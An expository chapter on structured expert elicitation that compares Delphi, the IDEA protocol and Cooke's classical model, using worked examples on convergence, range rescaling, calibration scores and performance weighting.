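Seven engineers estimate how many months a tunnel will take to build. Their answers are 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110, and the tunnel takes 50. The panel's average is 80, which is 30 months too high. The standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 20.

The facilitator reports the average, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The average stays where it was, as in the earlier example of four guesses, so the panel is still wrong by 30 months. But the standard deviation has halved to 10 months.

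The halved spread misleads anyone who uses it to judge the panel's reliability. In the first round of his experiments, Dalkey found that the average error was a roughly constant multiple of the spread, so a reader could estimate the error from the amount of disagreement. For the engineers' first answers the multiple is 30/20, or 1.5. Applying it to the second round gives an expected error of 15 months, but the actual error is still 30. In Dalkey's data too, the error was larger relative to the spread in round two than in round one, and he wrote that there was "good reason to assert that too much convergence has occurred".

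### Sackman's attack and the replies

Harsh criticism of Delphi came from inside RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and had no scientific validation. Sackman (1975), in *Delphi Critique*, examined about 150 studies and measured the method against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests. He accused practitioners of using vague questions, accepting snap judgments on complex issues and rarely criticising their own methods. He called the agreement they reported "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and he wanted companies and governments to stop using Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

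One of his figures illustrates "specious consensus" with the autokinetic effect, in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who judge the distance together settle on a shared estimate. In such a case, agreement is evidence only that people have influenced each other.

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes the reaction to Sackman's critique of Delphi. Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses. Another commentator, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. Sackman had conceded that he had not surveyed all the applications, and that he was suggesting, without proving, that most Delphi results were invalid. Helmer admitted that many criticisms of the method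 were justified and called for more research.

A better reply to Sackman is that Delphi doesn't require agreement. Dalkey expected that opinions might still differ widely at the end, and he took the median of the final answers so that nobody had to give in. On this view, Sackman was attacking facilitators who treat convergence as success. That is fair to the procedure on paper, but Dalkey and Helmer had set out to obtain a consensus, and the median pulls panelists toward it whether or not the facilitator wants it to.

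Delphi has a modestly good record on accuracy, which defenders can cite against the charge that the method is worthless for questions with checkable answers. That record doesn't show that agreement in the last round is itself evidence. It also gives the editor little reassurance, since nobody can check whether copied minds count once or twice.

Sackman also claimed that experts and laypeople give indistinguishable answers in most cases. OBrien collected comparisons that mostly support him. For example, 58 senior scientists and science administrators had taken part in a Delphi study of how technology would change American values. Welty repeated it with 192 engineering students, and later with 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences. Perhaps expertise matters little on such questions, or everyone was repeating opinions common at the time. In one study, however, experts wrote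 much better health plans than consumers did. On the evidence up to 1978, OBrien judged that Delphi's validity had still not been established.

### What to publish, and which answers are independent

Khodyakov and colleagues wrote their manual after fifteen years and more than forty Delphi studies, because they found existing guidance limited. They analyse stability and consensus separately, and they include a checklist, the Delphi Critical Appraisal Tool, for judging other people's studies. They also point to two sets of reporting standards, ACCORD for consensus methods in biomedicine and DELPHISTAR, then still in preparation, for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences.

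The manual's chapter on reporting includes the number of panelists who drop out between rounds. Dropouts can affect the panel's average as much as changes of mind. If three of the four sceptical philosophers tire of the questionnaires and leave, the average rises from 0.57 to 0.72 although nobody has revised anything.

Readers also need the first-round answers. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five senior software engineers to rank eight pieces of computer code by how hard they are to understand. The engineers worked through three rounds and saw anonymous summaries of each other's answers between rounds. The researchers then used the final consensus ranking as an approximation of the truth and tested fourteen measures of difficulty from 44 students against it. This was a sensible use of Delphi because no objective answer was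 available. But the engineers reached that ranking after reading each other's views, so it reflects, to an unknown degree, movement toward the group median. Running the same test against their first-round rankings would show how much the conclusions depend on that movement.

Only answers that panelists give before any feedback are procedurally independent. With fixed questions, these are the first-round answers. In a classical Delphi, the first estimates come in round two, after everyone has read a list of issues compiled from the panelists' suggestions. No one has seen another person's estimate by then, but the list may give hints. If one philosopher proposes the question "Does being exactly alike imply being the same?", the other eleven will look for that gap in the argument. An editor who wants to know how many would have found the gap unaided must collect their judgments before circulating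 the list.

Answers from later rounds are not independent, even though panelists still write them alone and without names.

Later answers can still be better than the first ones, particularly if panelists changed them after reading a good argument, so the editor should print both sets side by side. If eleven of the twelve philosophers approve the paper in round three, the editor would report that eight approved it before seeing anyone else's view and that three changed their minds afterwards, with the reasons those three gave.

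## The IDEA protocol: two private estimates with discussion between them

Delphi panelists can read one another's reasons but cannot question them. A philosopher who reads on an anonymous form that "exactly alike" does not imply "only one" may misunderstand the objection, and nobody is there to explain it. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a conversation between two private estimates.

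IDEA grew out of requests from the Australian government for better advice on biosecurity (keeping out pests and diseases). Its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Hemming and Burgman's *Who to Trust?* lists later uses, including modelling Australian rivers and planning purchases at Australia's Department of Defence.

### Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate

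*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives the fullest instructions. They suggest recruiting 10 to 20 people who differ in age, background and speciality. The facilitator explains the questions on a group call, and each panelist then has about two weeks to investigate them and send in a first private estimate.

During those weeks panelists must not discuss the questions with each other, but they may consult anyone else. Two philosophers could call the same specialist on personal identity without breaking this rule, and the editor would then receive two sealed answers based on one opinion. The question about prior exposure should therefore also cover the investigation period.

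The guide also advises the facilitator to hold back background data until participants have given their first estimates, because people anchor on whatever figures they receive. For the same reason, the editor should not send out a referee's report with the paper.

The facilitator then draws a graph for each question, showing every panelist's best guess and range under a code name, along with the group's average, and sends it to the panel with the panelists' comments. The editor's panelists would see eight marks at 0.8 and four at 0.1, so the sceptics' estimates would not be hidden in a quartile as they were in Delphi.

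The discussion can take place by email, by telephone or in person. The facilitator picks answers that differ and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The panelists compare evidence, test each other's reasoning and find out whether they have understood the question in the same way, but they are not asked to reach agreement.

Participants misunderstand questions more often than organisers expect. In a study of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, two questions turned out to be ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity. For another question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count on average in a two-minute tow behind a boat. During the discussion, one withdrew an estimate of 60 and replaced it with 0.6.

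The guide shows how much such a correction can matter. In one group, every estimate but one was 0.5 starfish or lower, yet the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, compared with the divers' count of 0.14. The median of the first estimates would already have been 0.5 or lower, so the protocol's use of the average exaggerates the gain from discussion. Still, the discussion corrected the person's mistake, whereas a median would only have limited its effect on the group's answer.

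Panelists make their second estimate in private, though the majority's view can still influence them, as in Delphi. In a meeting that has to end with one answer, as in SHELF, a dissenter must persuade the others, give way, or accept a joint distribution while privately disagreeing. In IDEA, a philosopher who has spent an hour defending the paper can lower their estimate to 0.3 without announcing a change of mind, and a sceptic who is tired of arguing can still write 0.1.

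To aggregate the answers, the analyst averages the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately, using equal weights or, as Hemming has illustrated, performance weights. The guide recommends this method because it is quick and participants understand it. Its developers admit that, in two analyses of a database of 73 elicitation studies, the method did poorly compared with fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and averaging the distributions.

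Suppose one engineer thinks a repair will cost between 0 and 2 million dollars, and another thinks between 8 and 10 million. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 4 to 6 million, which is as narrow as either engineer's own range and contains no figure that either considers plausible. Averaging their distributions instead would produce two separate humps, making the disagreement visible.

### Four questions about one number

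When the unknown is a quantity, the facilitator asks each panelist for four things in a fixed order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident the panelist is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how the value could turn out very low or very high before they settle on a best estimate. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers, such as a range of 0 to 1 for a probability. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the panelist thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which people rarely believe. About seven of every ten ranges a panelist gives at 70% confidence should contain the truth.

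People choose different levels of confidence, so the facilitator cannot compare their ranges directly. The analyst therefore rescales every range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the stated confidence and S the common level, then

**new lowest = B − (B − L) × S/C**

**new highest = B + (U − B) × S/C**

Suppose a marine scientist estimates how many weeks the water at a reef will stay above 28°C, giving a best guess of 6, a range of 4 to 9, and 60% confidence in that range. To rescale the range to 90% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower distance grows from 2 weeks to 3 and the upper from 3 weeks to 4.5, so the new range is 3 to 10.5 weeks.

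Participants often ask why they should choose a confidence level if the analyst will change it. The guide cites an experiment by Speirs-Bridge and others in which experts were less overconfident when they stated their own level and the analyst rescaled the ranges afterwards.

The rescaling is a rough approximation because it assumes that doubling a range's share of the probability doubles its width. Probability usually thins out away from the best guess, so each additional percentage point widens the range by more than the last. If the scientist's beliefs follow a bell curve on each side of 6, the true 90% range is about 2.1 to 11.9 weeks, and the rescaled range of 3 to 10.5 holds only about 79% of the probability. Rescaling can therefore make a cautious expert look overconfident. When an analyst shrinks a 95% range to 80%, the same assumption makes the range too wide.

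Hemming and colleagues report that better curves make little difference to the graphs or to the discussion, and they tell panelists to correct any rescaled range that does not match their beliefs. This is a good defence if the ranges are used only to start discussion, but a weaker one if someone later scores the panelists on them.

IDEA drops the fourth item here because the editor is asking for a probability. A philosopher whose best guess is 0.8, with a range from 0.6 to 0.9, would otherwise have to give the probability that the range contains the right probability, which few people can do sensibly.

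### Starfish, river water and sea temperature

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran the whole procedure by email and telephone on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish, the flow of a river and the temperature of the sea. Of the 305 people they invited, 76 gave first estimates, and the researchers assigned them at random to eight groups of nine or ten. Fifty-eight stayed for the second round, leaving five to nine in each group. The researchers could check 13 of the 14 events, but dropped the question on stranded turtles because the method for recording them changed during the study.

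The groups were more accurate than most of their own members. Hemming and colleagues measured error on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better and 0.31 is the worst possible score on a question. In the first round, the median participant scored 0.042 and the median group 0.032. Six of the eight groups became more accurate after the discussion, and the median group's error fell from 0.031 to 0.027 among participants who stayed for the second round. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, a difference of one event out of 13.

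Most of this gain came from averaging several people, and discussion added a little more. Of the 58 people in the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. But the typical participant changed only three of their 13 best guesses. When individuals changed a best guess, it moved closer to the truth about two times in three, but when a group's average changed, it did so only 52% of the time. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of conformity. If anything, participants held on to their first estimates too firmly.

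The researchers also averaged the estimates of all 58 participants as if they were one large group. The large group's error in the second round was 0.029, no better than an average small group's. We would expect this if the participants' errors were correlated.

The discussion may not have caused the small improvement. Every group saw feedback and talked, so there was no comparison group whose members reconsidered their estimates without either. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this. Delphi experiments that did include such a group gave mixed results, so the doubt is serious.

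News coverage also affected the panel's answers. Reports of coral bleaching began near the end of the first round and were appearing almost daily by the end of the discussion. Estimates of bleaching rose, even though the question was about southern reefs and many of the reports concerned the warmer northern ones. Restricting who could talk to whom would not have prevented this, because the participants were all reading the news.

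The study gives further reason to distrust reputation. Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own knowledge usefully predicted accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate participants. Participants nominated men as experts more than twice as often as women (85 nominations to 37). The men's 80% ranges typically contained the truth 61% of the time, against 81% for the women's, and the men's best guesses were slightly less accurate.

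### Will the finding replicate?

Judging philosophical arguments is more like deciding whether to believe a piece of research than like making estimates about starfish. The repliCATS project, based at the University of Melbourne, uses IDEA to assess research claims. Its participants read a claim from a paper in the social or behavioural sciences and estimate the probability that it will replicate, meaning that a new study will find a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

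In the project's validation study (Wintle et al., 2023), five groups of five people judged 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. After discussion, the groups classified 21 of the 25 (84%) correctly. The area under the curve was 0.94, which is the chance that the groups gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing would score 0.5.

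Participants who gave a wider range of reasons tended to be more accurate, and analysts on the project have tried giving them more weight.

Results were much worse for research on COVID-19. Marcoci and colleagues asked groups of experts and groups of novices about 100 claims from preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and compared their answers with the results of 35 new replications. After discussion, the experts classified 55% of the claims correctly and the novices 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of the claims replicated, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate as the novices and more accurate than the experts.

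Several things probably contribute to the gap between 84% and 55%.

Both scores are uncertain because the panels judged few claims. With 25 claims, a panel that scores 84% could have a long-run accuracy of anywhere from about 65% to 94%. With 35 claims, a score of 55% is compatible with about 39% to 70%. The figures for the COVID-19 study also changed between the preprint and the journal version, which reports accuracy of 61% for experts and 69% for novices on 29 replications. Still, small samples alone are unlikely to explain the 29-point gap between 84% and 55%.

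The claims also differed in how much a reader could learn from them. In the validation study, accurate participants more often mentioned the size of the effect and the reputation of the research field. A field's reputation would help little in judging claims about a subject that had existed for a few months. The 25 claims came from older research whose replications were finished, so a participant could have heard how some of them turned out.

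Classification accuracy counts estimates of 51% and 95% equally as predictions of success. If most claims lie near the middle, small changes in the panel's answers can turn many right classifications into wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem because it depends only on how the panel ranks the claims.

The same general procedure produced both an excellent score and one no better than a fixed guess, and most of the difference seems to come from the questions. The editor therefore cannot assume that a panel judging philosophy would also reach 84%. If accuracy on older social science findings does not carry over to new ones, it is probably a poor guide to accuracy on arguments about copied minds.

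Mody and colleagues have recently released judgments on about 4,000 research claims. Researchers can check the accuracy of these judgments only for claims that someone has also tried to replicate, but the data may show how panels change their minds across far more than 25 or 35 cases.

### Estimating how much AI helps a hacker

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI used IDEA in a field with very few past cases to learn from. Their 2025 paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, examines how an AI system's score on a test relates to the harm it could do. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and a scenario in which criminals attack a large company. Earlier forecasters had put the criminals' chance of creating working malware without AI at 25%. The researchers chose five puzzles, which the fastest human teams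 had solved in 7 to 330 minutes. For each puzzle, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the criminals were to succeed if that puzzle was the hardest their AI system could solve.

The experts' average answers were 30–35% for the AI systems of the time and 40–65% for a system that could solve every task in Cybench. The experts disagreed widely.

The organisers of the pilot compressed the protocol into a two-hour workshop. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write an estimate with reasons, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. Twenty people received invitations, eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, and they confirmed the misreading only in conversations after the workshop. Five minutes of discussion was evidently too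 short to discover such misreadings, which is one of the main purposes of discussion in IDEA.

The experts also typed their estimates into a shared online spreadsheet. An organiser who does this should hide each person's entries until everyone has finished, or the first estimates will not be private.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, gave the experts much more time. They break a risk into parts, such as the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the resulting damage. Experts answer the four-step questions for each part at about five levels of AI capability. Forecasters with strong track records join the discussion and question the experts' reasons. Because a risk model may have tens of parts, the two rounds are spread over a longer period, and one model can take up to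 a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the risk.

The researchers turn each expert's answers into distributions. A computer then repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws values for the whole model from that expert's distributions. Unlike averaging the ends of the experts' ranges, this keeps both views when two experts disagree as sharply as the engineers with the repair bill.

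They also tested whether a reviewer was checking the figures. Before sending an expert twelve probabilities to review, they falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This was only one person, but an editor could run a similar test by including a paper with a known flaw among those being reviewed.

In the companion study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates on one of nine risk models, with a discussion between rounds. The experts varied greatly in confidence. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 1. Disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable and so less like anything the experts had seen. The researchers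 advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

Nobody has scored these estimates against real attacks, so the studies show that IDEA is workable in this field but not that it is accurate. Expert time is the main obstacle. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cited the scarcity and cost of experts as reasons to try AI systems in their place, using the same kind of structured procedure.

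### The price of talking

Two versions of the editor's meeting illustrate how discussion can affect a panel. In both, eight philosophers start with an estimate of 0.8 and four with 0.1, so the average is 0.57.

In one version, the four sceptics explain the gap in the argument about copied minds. The other eight see it and drop to 0.3, and the average falls to 0.23. In the other version, a fluent defender of the paper convinces the sceptics that their sound objection is confused. They rise to 0.7, and the average climbs to 0.77. Either way, the editor receives twelve second-round estimates that lie close together, and cannot tell from them whether an objection or a fluent speaker produced the agreement.

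Discussion makes the panelists' answers more alike even when nobody learns anything. Suppose the twelve philosophers' errors correlate at 0.3 and each philosopher moves halfway towards the group's average, as the seven engineers did. The average does not change, but the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.66, and the twelve answers are then worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Each answer becomes more accurate because it now includes part of everyone else's, but for the same reason, an editor who treats the agreement as twelve separate judgments is counting the same opinions several times.

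Keeping the first-round estimates lets the editor undo that double counting. The editor can see that the panel split eight to four in both versions of the meeting, and can see which side moved. The written reasons then help the editor tell the two versions apart, because in the second the sceptics dropped an objection that nobody had answered.

The first round cannot make panelists independent if they were not already. It also does not show whether the second estimates improved because of the discussion or because people had time to think again, a question the reef study left open. An editor with 24 philosophers could partly answer it by letting half of them talk and asking the rest to reconsider alone. Without an answer key, the editor could not compare the two groups' accuracy, but could see whether discussion brings out objections that people thinking alone do not raise.

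With only twelve people, the editor can preserve some independence by holding two separate discussions of six and keeping each group's conclusions from the other, as the reef researchers did with their eight groups. If the editor splits the panel at random, there is about a 94% chance that each group contains at least one of the four sceptics, so both groups will probably hear the objection. If both then turn against the paper, they will have done so without influencing each other.

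## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by measured performance

The groups in the reef study gave every member's estimate the same weight, although some members were much more accurate than others. To give the better judges more weight, an organiser has to identify them, and credentials and colleagues' recommendations don't help much. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts. The organiser asks each expert some questions with checkable answers, scores the replies, and uses the scores to weight the expert's answers to the questions that matter.

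Cooke named his method the classical model because its scores come from classical statistics. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe its use in nuclear safety, in the World Health Organization's work on foodborne disease, and during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

### Questions with checkable answers

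Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones a decision-maker needs answered. The seed questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. One seed question in a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016, and the answer was 200.

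Nobody expects an expert to know that figure. For every question, the expert gives three values instead of one:

- the 5% quantile, which the true value has a 5% chance of falling below
- the 50% quantile, or median, which the true value is as likely to be above as below
- the 95% quantile, which the true value has a 5% chance of exceeding

The true value should lie between an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles on nine questions out of ten. Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no questions, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions.

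The method assumes that experts who do well on the seeds will also do well on the targets, so the seeds have to resemble the targets. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seeds that ask for predictions about the same subject as the targets. If a panel meeting in November 2019 has to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, the organisers can ask for the numbers from 2015 to 2018 if the only source is an official report due in December. Such reports are rare, so most organisers use unpublished data or a related subject. When a parasite turned up in a new species of oyster, organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

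Hanea and Nane also want the seeds to have the same format as the targets, because skill may not carry over from one kind of judgment to another. In two studies, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or longer with up to 35 target questions.

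### Scoring how often the truth falls where the expert said

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how many of the true values fell into each bin and compares the counts with those probabilities. With N seeds, let sₖ be the share of true values in bin k and pₖ the expert's probability for that bin. The analyst calculates

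**T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)**

T is a likelihood-ratio statistic that is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they move apart. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value of T, the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would get a T at least this large by chance. A score near 1 means the answers fit the expert's probabilities well, and a score near 0 means they almost certainly do not.

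Suppose two food-safety specialists, Ana and Ben, each answer ten seed questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected out of 10 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% quantile and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95% quantile | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| T | 0 | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 1 | 0.83 | 0.002 |

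For Ana, the two outer bins contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.1386, and the two middle bins contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.0942. Their sum is 0.0444, which multiplied by 2N = 20 gives 0.89. Her score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seeds, because a perfect match would require half a true value in each outer bin. An expert needs at least 20 seeds to score 1.

Ben's 90% ranges contained the true answer on only four of ten questions. A well-calibrated expert would miss six or more in about one of every 7,000 sets of ten questions, so Ben is almost certainly overconfident.

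The score is good at catching someone like Ben but poor at finer distinctions. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that ten seed questions reveal only large differences between experts. The chi-square approximation is also poor with so few questions.

Smaller differences in score can be arbitrary, as an example from Hanea and Nane shows. If Ana changed four of her medians so that each was exactly right, her counts could become 1, 6, 2 and 1, because a true value equal to the median counts in the bin below it. Her score would then fall from 0.83 to 0.39, even though her guesses had improved. Hanea and Nane therefore advise analysts to regard any score above about 0.05 as good and to ignore small differences. But the model's weights use the exact score, so small differences still affect them.

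### Rewarding narrow ranges

An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score therefore rewards narrower ranges.

For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's values, and the true value if it is known, and extends it by 10% at each end. If the answer is a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. Let rₖ be the fraction of this interval that the expert's bin k covers. Then

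**information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)**

The score is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole interval, and it rises as the expert concentrates the probability in a smaller part of it. The analyst averages the score over the seed questions.

If Ana typically answers 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, her bins cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the scale, and her information score is 0.55. Ben typically answers 40, 50 and 60, and his score is about 1.1. Here, halving the width of the 90% range roughly doubles the score.

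However, the score doesn't depend only on the width. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 scores about the same as Ben, because that expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

The true answers have almost no effect on the information score, so Ben could raise his by writing his three numbers closer together. The model needs a way to stop him from gaining influence by doing this.

### From scores to weights

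Cooke's solution is to multiply the two scores and to exclude anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off, α:

**weight ∝ accuracy × information, if accuracy ≥ α; otherwise 0**

The analyst then divides each product by the total so that the weights add up to 1. Ana's product is 0.83 × 0.55, or 0.46, and Ben's is 0.0018 × 1.1, or 0.002, so Ana gets 99.5% of the weight and Ben 0.5%. If their ranges had been equally narrow, Ben would have got 0.2%, so being twice as informative raised his weight very little. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, whereas accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more.

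Any cut-off above 0.0018 removes Ben. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn, combines the experts who remain, and scores the combination on the seeds as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the cut-off that gives the best combined score. The theory also requires some cut-off so that, over a long enough run of seeds, experts can expect the most weight only by stating what they really believe.

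A little luck can change the weights a great deal. If two of Ben's six misses had landed in his middle bins, his counts would have been 2, 3, 3 and 2. His accuracy would have risen from 0.002 to 0.10 and his weight from 0.5% to about 20%.

Analysts sometimes have to reassure experts who receive no weight. Hanea and Nane point out that these experts' answers still help to set the interval for each question. In a study of the ice sheets, only two experts had any weight in the final combination, but its accuracy score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the analysts removed an expert with zero weight. This is a weak example by Hanea and Nane's own standard, since both scores are well above 0.05.

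### Averaging the distributions

Finally, the analyst combines the experts' answers to each target question. The three quantiles do not specify a whole distribution, so the analyst fills in the rest by spreading each bin's probability evenly across the bin. If Fₑ(x) is the probability that expert e gives to the true value being x or less, the panel's probability is

**F(x) = Σ wₑ Fₑ(x)**

This weighted average is called a linear pool. Suppose the target question is what percentage of farms carry a certain bacterium. Ana answers 10, 20 and 40, and Ben answers 50, 55 and 60. Ana's distribution gives a 95% chance that the figure is 45% or lower, and Ben's gives 4.5%. The pooled probability is 50% with equal weights and 95% with performance weights.

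The IDEA guide uses the average of the experts' values instead. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that averaged quantiles were so overconfident in 18 of 33 studies that they failed the accuracy test at the 5% level.

Averaging experts' distributions also gives better single-number estimates than averaging their medians. On the ground-beef question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true figure of 200, whether or not the analysts weighted the experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues found that, across 570 forecasts, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that of an equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted pool, so the equal-weight pool's typical error was only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted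 pool's. Most of the improvement came from pooling distributions, which an organiser can do without seed questions.

### How often experts fail, and how well the weights work

Ben is more typical of experts than Ana. Cooke and colleagues examined 530 experts in 49 studies, and about three-quarters of them scored below 0.05 for accuracy. Hanea and Nane found almost the same proportion, 73%, among 322 experts in older studies. In seven of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, even the best expert scored below 0.05.

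Weighting experts by performance would make little sense if the low scorers were only tired or unlucky. To test this possibility, Cooke and colleagues took each panel's answers to each seed question and randomly assigned them to imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels.

If experts differed only by luck, a real panel's scores would look like those of its shuffled versions, and its average accuracy would beat 95% of them in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so experts evidently do differ in skill. Still, Cooke and colleagues expect that in about a fifth of panels the differences are no larger than luck would produce, so the weights in those panels would reflect noise.

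Testing whether weights based on some questions improve the answers to others is harder. Organisers rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so researchers split the seeds instead. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. In each, they set the weights using 80% of the seeds and scored the resulting pool on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for every possible split (45 when a study has ten seeds) and averaged the results.

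The performance-weighted pool had the higher combined score (accuracy times information) in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be 0.001. In the enlarged set, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting scored higher in 42 of 49 studies.

Performance weighting won by producing narrower distributions. In the 33 studies, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight pools, but only about 75% as accurate. In the larger set, the mean accuracy scores were 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss, because a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5.

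This defence is reasonable, but it shows how much the result depends on multiplying the two scores. Accuracy varies so widely between individual experts that it determines how they rank, but it hardly differs between the two pools, so the information score mostly determines which pool scores higher. With only two or three seed questions left for testing, the comparison is also a weak check on accuracy. An organiser who mainly wants to avoid false confidence could choose equal weights based on the same results.

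The average also hides failures. In the San Diego study, the performance-weighted pool won when Colson and Cooke scored it on the seeds used to set its weights, but it lost on held-out seeds at every split size.

The weights can be unstable. A 2018 study of the ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 seeds for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three seeds the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the splits validate the method but not any particular set of weights.

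### The objections, and Cooke's replies

The statistician Robert Clemen first asked, in 2008, whether performance weights would beat equal weights on new questions. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and scored the pool on the question he had removed. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the exercise and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the set to 40.

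Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the pool gives heads 50%.

If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so that expert gets 80% of the weight. The pool's probability of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for the removed tail. Removing a head shifts the pool just as far the other way. Each removal therefore lowers the probability that the pool gives to the outcome it is then tested on. Over the ten tosses, the probability that the pool assigns to the results falls to about 1% of its value with all the seeds in place.

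Cooke is right about the bias, although the example exaggerates it by using two experts who are both badly wrong. Leaving out a fifth of the seeds also biases the weights in this way, so the 26 wins in 33 probably understate the method's advantage on the combined score.

Clemen and others also complained that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule, under which experts do best only by reporting their true beliefs. An alternative is to score each answer with a proper rule and add up the scores. Cooke objects that an expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses would get the same total whether the coin landed heads 50 times or 100 times, so the total does not show whether the 50% was right. The classical model avoids this by comparing the whole set of answers with how often each outcome occurred. But it is guaranteed to reward honest answers most only over a long run of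 questions, and most studies have about ten.

Bolger and Rowe raised a more basic objection in 2015, claiming in the title of one paper that "only experimental evidence" would settle whether unequal weights are useful. Colson and Cooke's data come from commissioned studies that were not designed as experiments. The organisers chose the seed questions, and the researchers could not check whether the weights improved the answers to the target questions.

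Cooke's answer to sceptics is that experts and organisers should agree in advance on principles including openness, neutrality and empirical testing. Anyone who accepts these but rejects the method should say which further principle it breaks, and Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has. That may be a good argument for adopting the method, but it isn't the experiment that Bolger and Rowe asked for.

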